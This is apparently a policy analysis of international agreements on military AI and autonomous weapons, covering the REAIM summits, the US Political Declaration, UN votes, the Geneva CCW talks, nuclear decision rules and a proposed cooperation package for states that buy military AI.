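The proposed measures have acknowledged drawbacks. Painted marks or radio signals could show how autonomous a drone is, but a rival who misunderstood the signal might be worse off than one who had none. States could keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, but the dangerous areas are the ones whose ownership they dispute. Sharing good testing methods would make a rival's weapons safer but also more effective. Horowitz's later article favours sharing safety techniques that add no capability, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows what those would be for AI.

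Sceptics can point to problems with both confidence-building agreements and prohibition. The United States and China signed agreements on naval and air encounters in 1998 and 2014, but the incidents continued. China and India had several border agreements and still fought in the Himalayas in 2020. Prohibition has a more basic problem, because nobody can verify it. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No instrument does this for neural networks, and research on interpreting their internal workings has not produced evidence that all experts would accept.

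The Himalayan case is weaker evidence against such agreements than it appears. The soldiers there mostly fought without firearms, as their agreements required, and CNAS thinks this probably kept the death toll down. A measure that makes an accidental war between nuclear powers slightly less likely is worth having if it requires only a telephone line and an annual meeting. The sceptics have a stronger argument about deception, so the first measures should cover conduct that the other side can see for itself.

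Fujimoto and Benz accept that the time for full AI arms control may not have come and propose confidence-building for now. Starting with confidence-building is the better order for commands, except on nuclear launch, where the rule is simple, the parties are few, and there is no good reason to wait. Supporters of prohibition fear that talks about safe conduct will make the weapons look acceptable. CNAS similarly concedes that a vague code of conduct might weaken support for stronger measures, so a narrow agreement with specific rules is safer than a broad statement of good intentions.

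The number of bodies also affects the form of an agreement. Eight national commands make 28 possible pairs, only a few of them rivals, so separate hotlines are practical. Thirty-five offices make 595 pairs, so one shared contact list would serve them better.

| Rung | States now, and forecast for 2031 | Measures that fit | Measures to avoid | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating office | 10 with at least this; about 35 | Shared list of contacts; common form for reporting incidents; national inventories of AI systems; contract terms on suppliers' access and updates | Caps or bans, since offices are cheap and easy to rename | The office can't give orders to the units involved |
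| Operational command | 3 national commands; about 8 | Autonomous incidents agreement; hotlines between rival commanders; notice of deployments; published rules on returning fire; possibly limits on large uncrewed aircraft | Inspections of software; caps on small drones | Rules tend to fail where states dispute the territory |
| Separate service | None; 20 percent chance of at least one | Early notice of a planned service's mission, size and budget; exchanges of doctrine; talks among the two or three closest rivals before a law creates it | A worldwide ban on such services | A state can give the same work to another body |

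## Judging the agreements on military AI that exist or are proposed

Since 2023, governments have endorsed, voted for or agreed on about ten texts on military AI. None requires a state to open a hotline between commanders or to publish its rules on returning fire, the measures that would best suit the eight or so national commands expected by 2031.

Mishra and colleagues find several overlapping frameworks, all voluntary, and no global agreement. Some of these, such as the G20's 2019 principles and the G7's 2023 Hiroshima process, deal with AI in general and have little to do with armed forces. The table leaves those out and shows where three leading military powers stand on the main remaining texts.

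| Text | United States | China | Russia | Organizations and doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | General principles |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes, as author | No | No | Senior oversight, training, legal review |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | Yes | No | No | Human involvement in the use of force |
| Biden–Xi statement, Lima, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Not a party | One rule on nuclear decisions |
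| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | No | Yes | No | Further talks |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | No | No | No | Contact officials, chains of command, doctrine |
| Mandate on autonomous weapons, Geneva, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open until 2028 |

Only the Geneva mandate has all three, and nobody has yet written the instrument it is meant to produce.

### The summits on responsible military AI

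Dutch and South Korean diplomats started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, as a forum for governments, companies and academics. About 60 governments endorsed the outcome in The Hague, and about 60 endorsed the one in Seoul, which China attended but did not endorse. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the United States did not endorse the outcome either. Particle News' *35 nations back military AI principles at REAIM Spain summit* reports that 35 of the 85 participating countries had given their support by the close.

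That figure exaggerates the decline, because governments can endorse late. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45, so the fall from Seoul is about a quarter rather than two-fifths. Losing both leading AI powers matters more than either number. Of the ten states that already have a military body for AI or unmanned systems, only Britain, France, South Korea and Ukraine are on the list.

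The outcome document published by REAIM (2026) is the most relevant of these texts to military organizations. It encourages each state to name a national focal point, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", to set clear chains of command for operations that use AI, and to write accountability into its doctrine, tactics and rules of engagement. For cooperation between states, it recommends sharing national policies and oversight arrangements, keeping directories of contacts, visiting one another's centres of excellence, and "considering crisis-communication arrangements".

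Several of these suit coordinating offices well. But the document has no deadlines, and endorsers don't have to report what they did. A focal point may also be a single official with an extra title. Such an official isn't a standing body under the coding rule, so 45 new focal points might add nothing to the count of military AI organizations.

### The American declaration

The United States published its own text in 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it commit to having senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, training operators, reviewing new weapons for legality, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The February draft also included a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but American officials dropped it from the final version that November.

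By late 2024 the declaration had 58 endorsers, including every NATO member and seven of the ten states with a military AI body. China, Russia and India did not endorse it. The United States does not appear to have renounced the declaration, but there has been little public sign of activity under it since then. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy disparages earlier work on responsible AI, which suggests that US support has weakened.

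### Votes in the General Assembly

American diplomats voted for the UN General Assembly's resolution on military AI in 2024 and against its successor in 2025. They said the 2025 resolution risked creating "a global governance regime", according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). That objection seems exaggerated, since the resolution's main practical result was a three-day meeting.

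UN members met in Geneva in June 2026, without the United States, to discuss military AI. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that they considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to simple exchanges of information. Russia rejected any binding measure, and the only consensus was a general wish to keep talking.

The 2025 resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against. A separate yearly resolution on autonomous weapons received 166 votes in favour in December 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), and 164 a year later. It received 163 in the committee vote of October 2026, according to Stop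 Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support has hardly changed and has little room to grow. The number of opponents, which doubled from three to six between the 2024 and 2025 votes, is more informative.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. For the past three years, a group of experts has worked under a mandate to develop the elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, also took draft changes to countries outside the convention, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026).

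The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the document defines lethal autonomous weapons. The definition is progress after more than a decade of argument over the term.

The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Governments agreed to give the experts 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument, and will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The mandate uses the word "elaborate" because some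 countries objected to "negotiate", the conference president told AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss government called the outcome a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The Swiss have a point, since the experts have moved from listing elements to drafting an instrument, but the two-year wait is a serious drawback.

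The protocol on blinding lasers took 33 months to enter into force after its adoption in October 1995. At the same pace, a protocol adopted in November 2028 would take effect in August 2031. That is nearly four years after the American autonomous command is due to open and four months before the forecast period ends.

Consensus also makes failure likely, because one determined opponent can block a text. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that before the conference the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. Even if each of the 128 parties had only a 1 percent chance of blocking a text, independently of the others, the chance of consensus would be about 28 percent. In reality a few known opponents do most of the blocking, so persuading them matters far more than gaining another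 supporter.

A protocol would apply to the rules of engagement of national drone commands, and so to their doctrine. It would probably not apply to targeting software such as Maven, because a person approves each strike. Yet most armies will adopt this kind of AI first.

### Nuclear decisions

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first joint statement of its kind. The United States had already adopted the rule in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the statement didn't change American policy. Outsiders can't check whether it changed Chinese policy.

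The statement covers only the final decision, not the systems that inform it. A president who orders a launch because software mistook a flock of birds for missiles has still kept human control in this narrow sense. A 2025 UN resolution goes further and demands human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea.

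Those votes are poor evidence that the six want machines to launch missiles. The United States, Britain and France had already made much the same promise in a 2022 joint paper for a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. They evidently objected to the wording, or to taking instructions from the General Assembly on their nuclear forces. An agreement therefore has a better chance if the nuclear states negotiate it themselves, and Russia is the obvious next party to approach.

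### Do states endorse along alliance lines?

Kostyuk and Sidorova found that states published cybersecurity strategies somewhat sooner when more of their allies had done so. The list of states that endorsed the A Coruña text appears at first to show a much stronger version of this pattern. Excluding the United States, 24 of NATO's 31 members endorsed it (77 percent), compared with 21 of the 161 UN members outside NATO (13 percent). Those 21 include Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines, which have defence treaties with the United States.

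American pressure can't explain this, because the United States did not endorse the text. NATO membership isn't clearly the cause either, since EU membership fits about as well, with 22 of 27 members endorsing. All four EU members outside NATO endorsed the text, as did six of the eight NATO members outside the EU, not counting the United States. These groups are too small to separate the two explanations.

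US leadership may still matter. All 31 allies followed the United States into the 2023 declaration, but seven have not endorsed the Spanish text: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Some may simply be slow to do so. But Poland and the Baltic states also gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the treaty banning landmines, which suggests that fear of Russia has made them less willing to accept limits on weapons. Finland complicates this explanation, since it also left the landmine treaty but endorsed the Spanish text.

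Alliances hardly predict how states vote at the UN on military AI and autonomous weapons. The United States voted with Russia and North Korea against the resolutions on these subjects, while nearly all its allies voted in favour. Owning the weapons predicts a state's vote better. Five of the ten states with a military AI body (the United States, Russia, Israel, China and Poland) voted against the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons or abstained, compared with about 5 percent of the other states that voted.

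A long list of endorsers is weak evidence that an agreement will restrain anyone, because most endorsers are countries with little to give up.

### What endorsers did afterwards

Five states created their first military AI body in the past three years, and all but Russia have endorsed the American declaration. Four of the roughly 50 endorsers that had armed forces but no AI body before then created one, compared with one of more than 100 other states.

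The declaration probably deserves little of the credit. Its endorsers are richer than average and several feel threatened, and both conditions make adoption more likely even without a declaration. The text also doesn't require anyone to create a new body.

Changes in doctrine and policy match the list of endorsing states even less closely. India never endorsed the declaration, yet in 2024 it published a framework for trustworthy military AI whose principles, according to Mishra and colleagues, resemble the American ones. The United States, which wrote the declaration, has since moved away from it.

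South Korea is a more troubling case. It hosted the Seoul summit in September 2024, and a month later drones flew over Pyongyang in an operation that prosecutors blame on its then president. The Seoul text is about AI, and the drones may not have used any, so he didn't necessarily break it. But an agreement meant to prevent incidents would have to cover flights like these, and the summit texts don't.

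Nobody collects the evidence needed to judge the agreements better than this. Spain publishes a list of endorsers but no record of what each has changed. After three years of summits, the 2026 document still says the time has come to "take steps towards operationalization", which suggests that little had happened by then. An analyst could start by asking each of the 45 governments to name its focal point, since a government that can't has probably not done the harder things either.

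### What middle powers could do alone

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, suggest that the three summit hosts, the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain, could lead where Washington and Beijing won't. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* summarizes their case that the hosts could use the summits to develop confidence-building measures. Spain wants to take the A Coruña commitments into UN forums. At the June meeting, South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, asked states to work out follow-up steps for the General Assembly's autumn session.

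The forecast gives this idea some support. Of the eight national commands expected in 2031, about six would belong to states other than the United States, China and Russia. Most would be drone commands, probably near disputed borders or coasts, where an incidents agreement would be useful.

The difficulty is that an incidents agreement needs both rivals, and the A Coruña list mostly has one of each pair.

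| Endorsed | Rival that has not |
|---|---|
| Pakistan | India |
| South Korea | North Korea |
| Armenia | Azerbaijan |
| Morocco | Algeria |
| Ukraine | Russia |

Greece and Turkey are the main exception, as both endorsed. They could extend their 2020 NATO arrangement for avoiding military clashes, which includes a hotline, to cover uncrewed ships and aircraft. This agreement would be small and would not require a superpower to join, but it would test whether rules on autonomous encounters work between two armed forces that confront each other.

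Supporters of a ban could take the bolder step of asking the General Assembly to open treaty negotiations by vote. The 130 countries that want binding rules could then write them without Russian or American consent. Supporters can argue that the landmine treaty stigmatized mines even among countries that never joined, but that treaty has recently lost several members that feel threatened by Russia. Turkey, a major exporter of armed drones, abstained in a 2025 vote on autonomous weapons, so a new treaty might have many buyers and few manufacturers. It could still be useful if its members agreed not to import certain weapons, because most states will buy their autonomous weapons abroad.

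### A checklist, and one proposal put through it

Argüello, who heads the NPSGlobal Foundation, proposed a "minimal international cooperation package" for military AI in July 2026. Argüello argues that most states will buy their military AI from foreign companies and may become dependent on suppliers they can't supervise. The proposal calls for states to learn to check a supplier before it gets access to sensitive systems. States would ask which country's law the supplier must obey, whether it can change the software remotely, and whether the buyer can audit it.

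The package has eight parts: common terms, risk assessments, guidance on buying, legal and technical toolkits, audit practices, channels for reporting incidents, joint exercises, and secure updating and retirement of systems. Any state could take part without having to reveal sensitive capabilities.

| Question for any proposal | Argüello's package |
|---|---|
| Who has to act, and can they give the orders? | Mainly offices, which can change how they buy. Commands come in only through the incident channels. |
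| Are both sides of at least one rivalry taking part? | Not yet. No government appears to have sponsored it. |
| Can outsiders see compliance without inspecting software? | Partly. They can see contact lists and exercises, but not audits or risk assessments. |
| Would states have to do anything new? | Yes for most buyers. The United States already has much of it on paper. |
| Can it start before the bodies it covers settle into habits? | Yes. It needs no treaty, and most of the expected adopters have no office yet. |
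| Will it survive a reorganization or a change of government? | Only if the contact list names a duty officer or post that successors must fill. |
| Is it worth having if Washington and Beijing stay out? | Yes, since it is mainly for states that buy AI. |
| Could it spread the organizations it is meant to manage? | Probably. |

The last question is easy to forget. Giving a small ministry model contracts, training and a list of foreign contacts makes it cheaper to open an AI office, and foreign partners will expect to deal with one. Some ministries could then open offices well before they have specialists to staff them, as happened with several Latin American cyber commands. This is tolerable, and may even be good, for offices that only buy and supervise software, because a ministry is safer with an office that knows what it has bought than without one. The answer would need to be stricter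 for a programme that trained drone commanders.

The package is worth supporting for the 25 or so states likely to open an office by 2031, but it would do little to prevent a clash between rival drone commands. A sponsoring government should begin with the incident channels, because they are the only part that commands would use. Argentina, where the foundation is based, could not be the sponsor unless its policy changes. It abstained on the resolution that set up the June meeting where Argüello first presented these ideas.
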